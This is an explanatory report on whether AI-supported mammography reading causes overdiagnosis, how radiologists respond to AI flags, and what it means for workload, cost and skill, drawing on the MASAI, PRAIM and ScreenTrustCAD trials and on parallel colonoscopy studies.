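*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* explains that an overdiagnosed tumour is a real cancer, unlike a false alarm, which turns out to be benign. Schiaffino and colleagues note that nobody can tell which individual cancers are overdiagnosed. Doctors treat almost every cancer they find, and don't learn how it would have developed without treatment, so researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups of women.

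### How common overdiagnosis is without AI

Published estimates of overdiagnosis in ordinary mammography screening run from zero to about half of the cancers found. A study of more than 57,000 women in the British programme, led by Oleg Blyuss, put the figure at 3.7% of screen-detected cancers (Allegretto, *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*). An independent British panel, cited by Bertolaccini and colleagues, estimated 11% to 19%. *Mammographic screening*, a 2025 review, gives about one in seven for women screened every two years from age 50 to 74. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) gives 33% for Slovenia, with a confidence interval from 25% to 43%.

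These differences affect whether screening looks worthwhile. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite figures in which screening 1,000 women saves eight lives and overdiagnoses four cancers, or 0.5 overdiagnosed cancers for each death prevented. The 2025 review gives about five for each death prevented, roughly ten times as many.

Much of the disagreement about overdiagnosis comes from how it is measured. The most direct method uses old randomised trials that invited only one group to screening. *Harms and benefits of mammographic screening for breast cancer in Brazil* describes the calculation, which subtracts the cancers in the control group from those in the screened group and divides the difference by the number found during screening. The count must continue for years after screening stops (five, in this case), because lead time alone initially gives the screened group more diagnosed cancers.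 The trial must also never have offered screening to the control group, or that group's harmless cancers would be found too and the difference would disappear.

Researchers without such a trial have to estimate how many cancers would have occurred without screening. A Norwegian analysis, *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, assumed that the incidence of all other breast cancer had stayed at its 1980 to 1985 level. If breast cancer has become more common since then for reasons other than screening, this method counts the increase as overdiagnosis.

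Slovenia offered a better comparison, because its programme began in one region in 2008 and took until 2019 to reach the whole country. Vratanar and Pohar Perme compared invited women with women of the same age whom the programme had not yet reached. The invited women had more cancers until about age 70, when screening ended and their incidence dropped. Lead time should produce such a drop, since a cancer found at 69 cannot be newly diagnosed at 71.

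They then fitted two explanations to the data. If every screen-detected cancer would eventually have caused symptoms, the average lead time had to be 3.8 years to account for the excess. If some would never have caused symptoms, the best fit was that 30% were harmless and the rest had an average lead time of 1.8 years. Another 3% were growing, but the woman would have died of something else first. The second explanation fitted significantly better. Because long lead times and harmless cancers produce a similar excess, distinguishing between them required thousands of cancers and a statistical model.

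Estimates also depend on the denominator. The Slovenian estimate is 33% of screen-detected cancers, but about 22% of all cancers among invited women, including those found through symptoms.

The definition of overdiagnosis matters even more for DCIS. *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2025) simulated the Dutch screening programme and estimated that 20% of DCIS is overdiagnosed. The estimate ranged from 18% to 94% when only the definition was changed.

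### Adding up the cancers in MASAI

Both groups in MASAI had screening, so the question is whether AI adds to the overdiagnosis that double reading already causes. The trial randomly assigned women to two groups of almost equal size, so the groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. By the end of follow-up, the AI group had 420 known cancers (338 found at screening and 82 interval cancers) and the control group had 355 (262 and 93). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so 65 more women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosis.

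Chance could explain part of the gap, since the AI group may have included more women with cancer. The AI group's total was 18% higher, with a 95% range of 2% to 36% by the approximation used earlier for interval cancers. That range corresponds to about 10 to 130 extra cancers, so chance is unlikely to explain all 65 but could explain many of them.

Lead time could also explain the extra cancers. Women in the Swedish programme have their next screen after 18 months to two years, and the trial's count stops at about that point. A tumour found now that would otherwise have caused symptoms after three years counts as an extra cancer, but the matching drop in later diagnoses comes too late to be included.

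The Slovenian estimates suggest roughly how many of the 76 extra cancers would have surfaced within two years if screening had not found them.

| Assumption about the 76 extra cancers | Expected fall in interval cancers |
|---|---|
| All would have caused symptoms, average lead time 1.8 years | 51 |
| 30% harmless, the rest with an average lead time of 1.8 years | 36 |
| All would have caused symptoms, average lead time 3.8 years | 31 |
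| All harmless | 0 |
| Observed in MASAI | 11 (95% range: 33 fewer to 17 more) |

The observed fall is smaller than lead time alone would predict, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. The third row is within the range of chance variation, and the second is just outside it. The figure of 76 is also uncertain, because the trial's confidence interval for detection gives a range of about 24 to 134. Tumours that only AI detects may also be at an earlier stage than the average screen-detected cancer in Slovenia, in which case they would take longer to cause symptoms.

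Removing the second reader also complicates the comparison. The 76 and the 11 are both net figures, because the AI group found some cancers that double reading would have missed and probably missed some that double reading would have found. If the missed cancers were fast-growing, they would have appeared as interval cancers and hidden some of the benefit from earlier detection.

The remaining possible explanation is overdiagnosis. The follow-up is too short to use the formula from the old screening trials, which would give 65 ÷ 338, or 19%. If the extra cancers are overdiagnosed as often as other screen-detected cancers, about 3 of the 76 would be harmless at Blyuss's rate and about 25 at the Slovenian rate.

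### Harmless cancers raise sensitivity

MASAI's rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, cannot show whether the extra cancers were detected earlier or overdiagnosed, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a detection and never as an interval cancer. If all 65 surplus cancers were harmless, the AI group's sensitivity for the remaining cancers would be 273 ÷ 355, or 76.9%, and more than half of the gain would disappear. Overdiagnosis inflates the control group's sensitivity too. If a third of that group's 262 screen-detected cancers were harmless, as the Slovenian estimate suggests, double reading found only about 65% of the cancers that mattered.

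### Which types of cancer increased

The surplus can be divided by cancer type using the MASAI reports on screen-detected and interval cancers. Some figures below come from subtraction, and the luminal A row includes a few invasive cancers of unknown type.

| | At screening: AI | At screening: no AI | Interval: AI | Interval: no AI | Difference in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 | 45 | 7 | 4 | +26 |
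| Invasive, luminal A | 172 | 140 | 32 | 30 | +34 |
| Invasive, other types | 98 | 77 | 43 | 59 | +5 |
| All | 338 | 262 | 82 | 93 | +65 |

The bottom row of invasive cancers, which contains the more aggressive types, fits the pattern expected from earlier detection. Screening with AI found 21 more of these cancers and 16 fewer appeared afterwards, so the totals are nearly equal. The numbers are small, but this is the best evidence in the trial that some of the extra cancers were clinically important.

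Slow-growing luminal A cancers and in situ cancers make up 60 of the 65. Screening with AI found 55 more of them, and the number diagnosed afterwards did not fall. This fits overdiagnosis, but it also fits lead time, because slow-growing cancers take longest to cause symptoms. The in situ row is especially hard to interpret because DCIS that progresses may be diagnosed later as an invasive cancer. Finding more DCIS could therefore have prevented some of the invasive interval cancers in the rows below.

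The in situ row shows that detection of in situ cancer rose by 51% with AI. Gommers and colleagues nevertheless report higher sensitivity with AI only for invasive cancer. Because in situ cancers rarely surface between screens, sensitivity for them was just over 90% in both groups and had almost no room to rise.

DCIS made up a larger share of the increase in the German study, PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues report that, after adjustment, DCIS rose by 67.6%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the confidence interval runs from a 4.3% fall to a 21.3% rise, so the data are compatible with no increase in invasive cancer.

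The 204 cancers that radiologists found after accepting an alert are less worrying, because 142 (70%) were invasive, the same share as among MASAI's 76 extra cancers, and 61 were DCIS. DCIS was still more common among these 204 than among all the cancers in the study.

The rate of grade 3 cancers, the most abnormal-looking kind, was 28.7% lower in PRAIM's AI group than in the control group. Earlier detection might reduce grade 3 cancers in later screening rounds, but it cannot do so in the same round, because a tumour's grade on the day of screening doesn't depend on who reads the mammogram. The radiologists may have missed more of these cancers when they used AI, or the two groups may have differed to begin with, because radiologists chose when to use it. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, since the confidence interval only just excludes no change and the team compared many categories.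 The grade was also missing for more of the invasive cancers in the AI group (5%) than in the control group (2%).

### How much the tumour types reassure

Hernström and colleagues argue in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the extra cancers in MASAI were clinically relevant. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 46 had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of 20 mm or less, most of which (45) measured 11 to 20 mm. Screening found 16 triple-negative cancers in the AI group and 6 in the control group. Of the 21 extra cases of DCIS, 12 were high-grade, 9 intermediate and none low-grade.

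Bertolaccini and colleagues interpret the small, invasive, node-negative cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The women's median age of 54 supports this interpretation, because few of them would die of something else before a growing tumour caused symptoms.

But small size and clear lymph nodes are weak evidence of earlier detection, because harmless cancers would have them too. Grade is more informative and less reassuring, since 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1, the least abnormal-looking kind. Schiaffino and colleagues explain that slow-growing, low-grade cancers are more likely to be overdiagnosed. These cancers also more often have calcium deposits or a star-shaped outline, which make them easier to see on a mammogram. Any human or software reader that gets better at spotting these signs will tend to find more such cancers.

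High-grade DCIS may be only a little less likely to be overdiagnosed than lower grades. Poelhekken and colleagues estimate that 24% of grade 1 DCIS, 20% of grade 2 and 18% of grade 3 is overdiagnosed. An earlier model they cite gives much higher figures of 60%, 56% and 45%, but the differences between grades are still modest. Both results come from simulations, and too little untreated high-grade DCIS has been observed to check them. Still, they weaken the argument that MASAI avoided overdiagnosis because it found no extra low-grade DCIS.

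The proportion of advanced cancers can also be misleading. In MASAI, 29% of screen-detected cancers in the control group were at stage 2 or above, compared with 22% in the AI group, but the number of these cancers was almost the same (76 and 73). The proportion was lower in the AI group because screening found more early cancers there, and it would have been lower even if all the extra cancers were harmless.

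After MASAI's first report, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that a similar mix of grades and subtypes in the two groups would lessen fears of overdiagnosis. The mix was fairly similar, apart from the additional grade 1 cancers, which makes it less likely that AI finds mostly harmless cancers. But some of the cancers that radiologists already find are overdiagnosed, so if the extra cancers resemble them, some of those will be overdiagnosed too.

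The in situ share of the extra cancers also fell during the trial. According to Hernström and colleagues, it was about half among the first 80,000 women but 30% for the whole trial, so hardly any of the 35 extra cancers among the last 26,000 women can have been in situ. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with AI. With so few cancers, the change may equally be due to chance, which is a reason not to rely much on the exact proportions.

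The extra cancers found in MASAI probably include both aggressive tumours caught early and slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. Tumour types alone are not enough to estimate the proportion of each.

### What the next screening rounds could show

The next screening round offers a more direct test. If AI found the 65 extra cancers early, the next round should find about 65 fewer cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group. If the extra cancers are harmless tumours that radiologists would never have noticed, the AI group will not have fewer cancers in the next round, and the gap in total cancers found will remain.

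MASAI is large enough for this test to be useful. If the next round again finds 262 cancers in the control group, a shortfall of 65 in the AI group would have about an 85% chance of being statistically significant. If only half of the surplus came from earlier detection, the chance would be about 30%.

The test works only if radiologists read the control group's next mammograms without AI. If they use AI for everyone, they will find the control group's harmless tumours too, and the totals will even out as if AI had merely found cancers earlier. The same problem arises when a screening trial offers screening to its control group at the end. It is a practical concern in Sweden, where many regions have already started using AI.

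Even if the control group later caught up completely in the number of cancers found, that would not prove that women benefited from AI. Double reading also finds harmless cancers, and AI might find the same ones two years sooner. A complete catch-up would show that AI does not add to the overdiagnosis that screening already causes, but not that finding cancers sooner improves treatment.

Counting all cancers over several screening rounds would show more clearly whether the extra cancers reflect earlier detection or overdiagnosis. When a programme uses AI in every round, earlier detection causes a surplus that grows at first and then levels off, because each cancer found early is one fewer to find later. Overdiagnosis adds new harmless cancers in every round, so the surplus keeps growing.

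Researchers could measure benefit sooner by counting advanced cancers per 1,000 women, whether found through screening or symptoms. In MASAI so far, the AI group had 82 tumours at stage T2 or above (44 found at screening and 38 between screens), while the control group had 96 (48 and 48). That is 15% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval is from 37% fewer to 14% more. The next screening round should be more informative, because by then earlier detection would have had time to reduce the number of large tumours found at screening.

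PRAIM offers another way to learn what the extra cancers would have done. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and those women were not recalled in response to the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues suggest following them to see how many develop cancer between screens or in the next round. Few later cancers would suggest that the radiologists were right to dismiss the alerts. The first randomised trials that monitor DCIS instead of treating it will also help, but Poelhekken and colleagues note that they cover only the lower grades.

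A reduction in deaths would be the most convincing evidence, but MASAI is far too small to show one. Bertolaccini and colleagues give a five-year relative survival of 91% for breast cancer in the United States. At that rate, about 32 of the 355 women with cancer in the control group would die of it within five years. If AI prevented a fifth of those deaths, the difference would be about six deaths. Larger trials also take a long time. AgeX, a British trial of screening women just outside the usual age range, is due to publish its first report on deaths in 2027–28 and its final one in 2032–33, according to the University of Oxford.

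By December 2026, no trial of AI-supported reading had reported cancers in the next screening round, cumulative incidence over several rounds, or deaths. The Stockholm MRI trial included large tumours found at the next mammogram, but it tested an extra scan for selected women rather than a new way of reading mammograms. Kristina Lång told ecancer that studies of MASAI's later screening rounds are still needed. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022 and were due for their next mammogram by the end of 2024, so most of the next-round cancers have probably been diagnosed already.

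## How radiologists respond to AI, and what happens to their workload

In the trials described so far, radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. The software could increase the number of cancers found only by changing those decisions, and it could save time only by reducing the radiologists' work. A screening trial therefore tests the radiologists and software together, and the same software may perform well with some radiologists and poorly with others.

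### Whose flags the panel believed

In the Stockholm study ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists on the consensus panel knew which readers had flagged each woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's decisions for 54,991 women. The table leaves out women flagged by all three readers.

| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled |
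|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists, but not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the software. But among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the software were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Dembrower called this the most important finding, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

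AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the team had worried that radiologists might agree with the software too often when it was wrong, or too rarely when it was right. The table suggests that they trusted it too little, especially its negative results. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the software did not, the panel recalled 40 women for each cancer it found. If the panel had given more weight to the software's result, it would have spared many of these women a false alarm but might have missed some of the nine cancers.

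It is harder to tell whether the panel dismissed too many of the software's own flags. A panel that recalls only the most obvious cases will find cancer in a large share of them, even if it judges the rest badly. The answer depends on how many of the 1,800 women it sent home had cancer, which is unknown because they had no further tests.

Archived mammograms with long follow-up can partly fill this gap. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 British readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 old cases from two London centres, without knowing the outcomes. The cases included 136 women who later had an interval cancer. Before arbitration, one radiologist plus Google's software had flagged 44 of these cancers, and two radiologists had flagged 21. After arbitration, the numbers fell to 12 and 8, so the lead for the radiologist with software shrank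 from 23 cancers to four.

Altogether, the pairs overruled 93 correct flags from the software. In the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's location, the software had marked only the right place in 24, only wrong places in 36, and both in 24. The pairs also overruled 2,307 false flags, or about 25 for each correct flag they dismissed. Readers who dismiss most flags are therefore usually right, and some of the cancers they dismiss would be hard for anyone to recognise. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five answers. Twelve thought it unreliable when a woman had earlier mammograms, which it could not use for comparison.

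Radiologists may also judge an opinion more harshly because it comes from software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the marks of a first reader, either AI or another radiologist. The odds that the four corrected a first reader's error were about twice as high when the first reader was AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was AI or a person. This extra scrutiny is useful when the software is wrong, but the radiologists also dismissed 13 of its correct marks.

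### From alert to diagnosis in Germany

PRAIM shows what happened to the software's "safety net" alerts in routine screening. The counts come from Eisemann and colleagues.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
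| Service recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

About one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, far better than the old CAD software, which made 400 false marks for each true one. Radiologists still rejected half of the alerts, and half of the women whose alerts they accepted were not recalled. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

As in Stockholm, radiologists also recalled many women on their own suspicion when the software had not flagged the examination, and a few of these women had cancer. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 20 had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three when radiologists accepted an alert.

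### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Experiments on automation bias have found that radiologists can also trust AI too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct grade for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

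Sánchez warns against applying these figures to practice, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong. A wrong grade also does not always lead to a wrong recall decision. Smaller errors can still mislead radiologists. In a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one grade. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* reports that the six radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases. This fell to about 17% when heat maps showed which parts of the image had influenced the software. But the radiologists used the heat maps in their last session, so practice may have helped.

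In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 examinations alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. When the software missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). An eye tracker recorded only slightly fewer gaze pauses on these examinations (0.44 per second instead of 0.47), so the readers may have looked at many of the missed cancers and judged them harmless.

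When the software wrongly marked healthy breasts, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, whereas automation bias would have lowered it. The likely reason is that the marks came with scores, and a low score can be reassuring. On one normal mammogram, the marks scored 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Readers seem to have become less willing to recall anyone unless the software gave a high score.

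A Swedish experiment found a similar shift. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists double-read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The experiment used the same AI product as the ScreenTrustCAD trial.

| Who read | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
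| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, both figures moved towards the software's. After seeing its result, the radiologists changed a reading from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious only six times. The woman had cancer in 57 of those 168 readings. The software's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so its results moved the radiologists back towards the caution about recalls that ordinary screening requires.

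Radiologists benefit from the software's guidance when it is right. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 examinations. With AI, the radiologists looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and spent longer on the cancers, and their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This narrower attention could also lead them to miss cancers that the software fails to mark.

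### Signs of automation bias in live screening

Software errors are much more common in the experiments than in a clinic. In the Nottingham test set, the software missed 14 of 40 cancers, while good systems flag around nine in ten of the cancers that radiologists find in screening. Suppose radiologists working alone would find 100 cancers, and the software fails to flag ten of them. If that reduced the radiologists' sensitivity for those ten as much as it did in Nottingham, they would miss four or five. This loss wouldn't show in a trial's overall detection rate if the software helped them find enough other cancers to offset it. The higher detection rates in MASAI and PRAIM show that AI helped overall, but they don't rule out automation bias.

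In PRAIM, radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 among 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. This rough estimate from the published counts suggests that they may have missed as many as 16 cancers because of the tag.

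This evidence is weak because the groups were not randomly assigned and the 95% range, by the approximation used for MASAI, runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about 70%. A loss of sixteen cancers would also be small compared with the 204 found after alerts. Still, the result is what we would expect from automation bias in a working service. PRAIM's software limited this bias by showing its alerts only after the radiologist had made a decision, but it showed the normal tag before then.

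Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the normal tag might make automation bias useful by discouraging false alarms. The raw counts don't support this, because radiologists recalled 1.2% of women with normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues also point out that the radiologists were still learning to use the software and may behave differently as they get used to it.

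### Fewer readings, less time saved

Studies usually measure workload by the number of readings. AI reduced that number by 44% in MASAI and 64% in the Spanish AITIC trial, but the readings it removes tend to be the quickest. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. Because a few readings took much longer, the mean times were higher, at 39 seconds for normal-tagged examinations and 67 seconds for the rest. Based on those means, not reading the 57% of examinations tagged as normal would save about 43% of reading time.

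The PRAIM team could not time the control group, so the study does not show that AI made reading faster. Experiments have had mixed results. AI made no clear difference to reading time in the study by Gommers and colleagues, but in the one by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI. In Nottingham, examinations with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, and those with none took 25.

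Replacing a reader with AI also creates more disagreements to settle. In the London arbitration study, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. At the other centre, which reviewed every proposed recall, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that initial readings fell by 46% and arbitration readings rose by 60% at five British services. Total reading time fell by 32%, assuming that an arbitration reading takes five times as long as an initial one. In some services, radiographers do initial readings but not arbitration, so AI could reduce their work while giving scarce radiologists more to do.

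Extra arbitration can be quick. De Vries and colleagues report that senior readers in Aberdeen dealt with about 90% of the software's additional flags at least as quickly as they would read a routine mammogram. The readers dismissed more than half after checking earlier images.

Assessing a recalled woman takes radiologists far more time than reading her mammograms. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated how radiologists at Norway's 16 breast centres spent their time in 2024. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 work-years, only 9% of their working time, because they also assess recalled women and patients with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 work-years. But if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take 4.6 work-years, more than AI would save.

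The study assumes that a reading takes one minute and the assessment of a recalled woman takes an hour. AI saves one minute per woman screened, so one extra recall for every 60 women would cancel the saving. In Norway, the break-even recall rate would be about 4.9%, or about 4.3% using the measured average reading time of 41 seconds.

A rise to 5.5% is pessimistic for this use of AI, since replacing one radiologist with AI in Stockholm slightly lowered recalls, and recalls in MASAI rose by less than 0.2 percentage points. AI would probably reduce Norwegian radiologists' total work, but by at most about 4.5%. Hovda and colleagues conclude that its main benefit might be greater sensitivity.

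### Whether AI saves money

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, modelled 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. AI reduced the cost of human reading by €20,703, but the software licence cost €20,840.

The model nevertheless predicted a total saving of €59,320 and a gain of 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). All of the saving came from lower cancer treatment costs, because screening itself cost slightly more with AI. Lyth and colleagues assumed that every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have become an interval cancer. This assumption rules out any additional overdiagnosis, and it roughly halved the number of interval cancers in the model. MASAI later found a 12% reduction, with a confidence interval that excludes a halving. The predicted health gain is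 therefore probably much too large, and the saving may not exist.

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, used ScreenTrustCAD's results to model the British programme.

| Who reads | Lifetime cost per woman invited, compared with two readers | Gain in quality-adjusted life years |
|---|---|---|
| One reader plus AI | £31 less | 0.00019 |
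| AI alone | £160 less | 0.00009 |
| Two readers plus AI | £73 more | 0.00023 |

A gain of 0.00019 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) is about 100 minutes of healthy life per woman. The confidence interval for AI alone includes a loss of health. Adding AI to two readers gives the largest health gain, but it costs about £317,000 per QALY, far above the £20,000 threshold that Hill and Roadevin use.

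The British savings depend heavily on the price of a reading. Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost at £25.11, while the Swedish model used €2.70. The British figure includes an allowance for workload and arbitration, but at 50 readings an hour it would still come to more than £1,200 an hour. Hill and Roadevin estimate that the AI licence, computing and oversight cost £5.91 per examination, so if a reading costs closer to the Swedish figure, AI is more expensive than the reader it replaces. Better health or a shortage of radiologists would then have to be the main reason to use AI.

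### Practice and skill

Radiologists keep their skill partly by reading many mammograms, and they would read fewer if AI replaced one of the two readers. In Norway, 95 radiologists shared about 494,000 screening readings in 2024, an average of 5,200 each. With AI as one reader, that average would fall to 2,600, and the screen-detected cancers each radiologist saw would fall from about 33 a year to 16. Most of the radiologists in the MASAI trial read at least 5,000 examinations a year, so a service that used AI this way for years might no longer have readers with as much practice as those in the trial.

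If AI triage leaves low-risk examinations unread, radiologists still see most of the cancers but far fewer normal breasts. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists reading without AI from a list with a high proportion of cancers recalled a third of the healthy women, compared with 2% in the original screening. The study exaggerates the problem, because half of the women had cancer and the radiologists could not see earlier mammograms. But services that sort examinations by risk should still expect radiologists' recall thresholds to change.

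Researchers have reported a loss of unaided skill among doctors who use AI in colonoscopy, but the evidence from breast imaging is indirect and comes mostly from trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, wrong AI estimates lowered the share of correct management decisions from 84% to 67%. Early-stage trainees accounted for most of the fall. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees whose confidence changed but whose grade did not mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. These studies measure reliance on AI during a task, and do not show that using AI makes radiologists worse at working without it.

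A screening service could easily overlook a loss of skill among its radiologists, because good software would keep the overall detection rate high. The loss would matter most when the software misses a visible cancer or cannot read an examination. In Aberdeen, the software could not read about a tenth of the examinations it received.

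## Trials of AI outside breast screening

Researchers have tested AI with real users in several other fields, and in some of them people benefited far less than one would expect from the system's own scores. Colonoscopy is the closest parallel to mammography. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancer. AI software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

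During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist can check the AI's mark within seconds, so a false mark does much less harm than in mammography, where it may lead to a recall. Removing an adenoma can also prevent a cancer, whereas mammography can only find one earlier.

### More polyps, most of them small

*New artificial intelligence system* (Hassan, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) tested GI Genius, a commercial product, on recorded colonoscopies. The software marked 337 of 338 polyps. Endoscopists had found all 338 during the original examinations, so the test could not show whether the software would find polyps that they miss.

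Sánchez describes two randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy that measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, it was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it. Endoscopists working without AI had evidently been missing adenomas that they could recognise when the software pointed them out.

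Experts disagree about whether this helps patients, because most of the additional adenomas are small. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Neither trial measured cancers or deaths.

The main argument for removing more adenomas is that patients of endoscopists with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But these endoscopists may also be more careful and miss fewer large or flat growths. Software that mostly helps find tiny polyps could therefore raise the detection rate without preventing as many cancers as this association suggests.

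*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that endoscopists using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Like overdiagnosis in breast screening, these removals cost money and worry patients without preventing cancer, although removing a polyp burdens patients far less than cancer treatment does. According to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), the ACCEPT study should help settle the dispute by measuring bowel cancer cases and deaths.

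AI has also looked less useful in everyday practice. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which AI did not significantly increase adenoma detection overall. Experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 44% of patients when using AI and 43% without it. With AI, they did find more sessile serrated lesions (in 27% of patients instead of 11%), flat growths that are easy to miss and can also become cancer.

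*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that also found no significant benefit. In breast screening, by contrast, the non-randomised studies found larger gains than the trials. Endoscopists in ordinary clinics may pay less attention to the software's boxes than trial participants do. Some endoscopists in Pedersen's study found the software's sound disturbing and its false marks tiring.

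### Detection after the software is switched off

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that endoscopists in Poland became worse at finding adenomas without AI after their clinics introduced it for some examinations. In examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study compared different patients in different periods. Even in examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before AI was introduced. If the endoscopists had only become dependent on the software, they should have detected adenomas at least as often with it as they had before. The later patients may therefore have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the clinics.

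Pedersen and colleagues studied the same question in Norway with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. The team counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
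| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists but made no clear difference to the experienced ones, and neither group became significantly better or worse afterwards. For the experienced group, the confidence interval just excludes a decline as large as the Polish one (the Polish odds ratio was about 0.73, and the interval's lower limit is 0.76). The result for the inexperienced group is less certain because three of its members each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

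The two studies may both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, doctors would regain their skill after a clinic gave up AI, but they might not have time to do so if its software failed for a day.

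### Members of the public asking for medical advice

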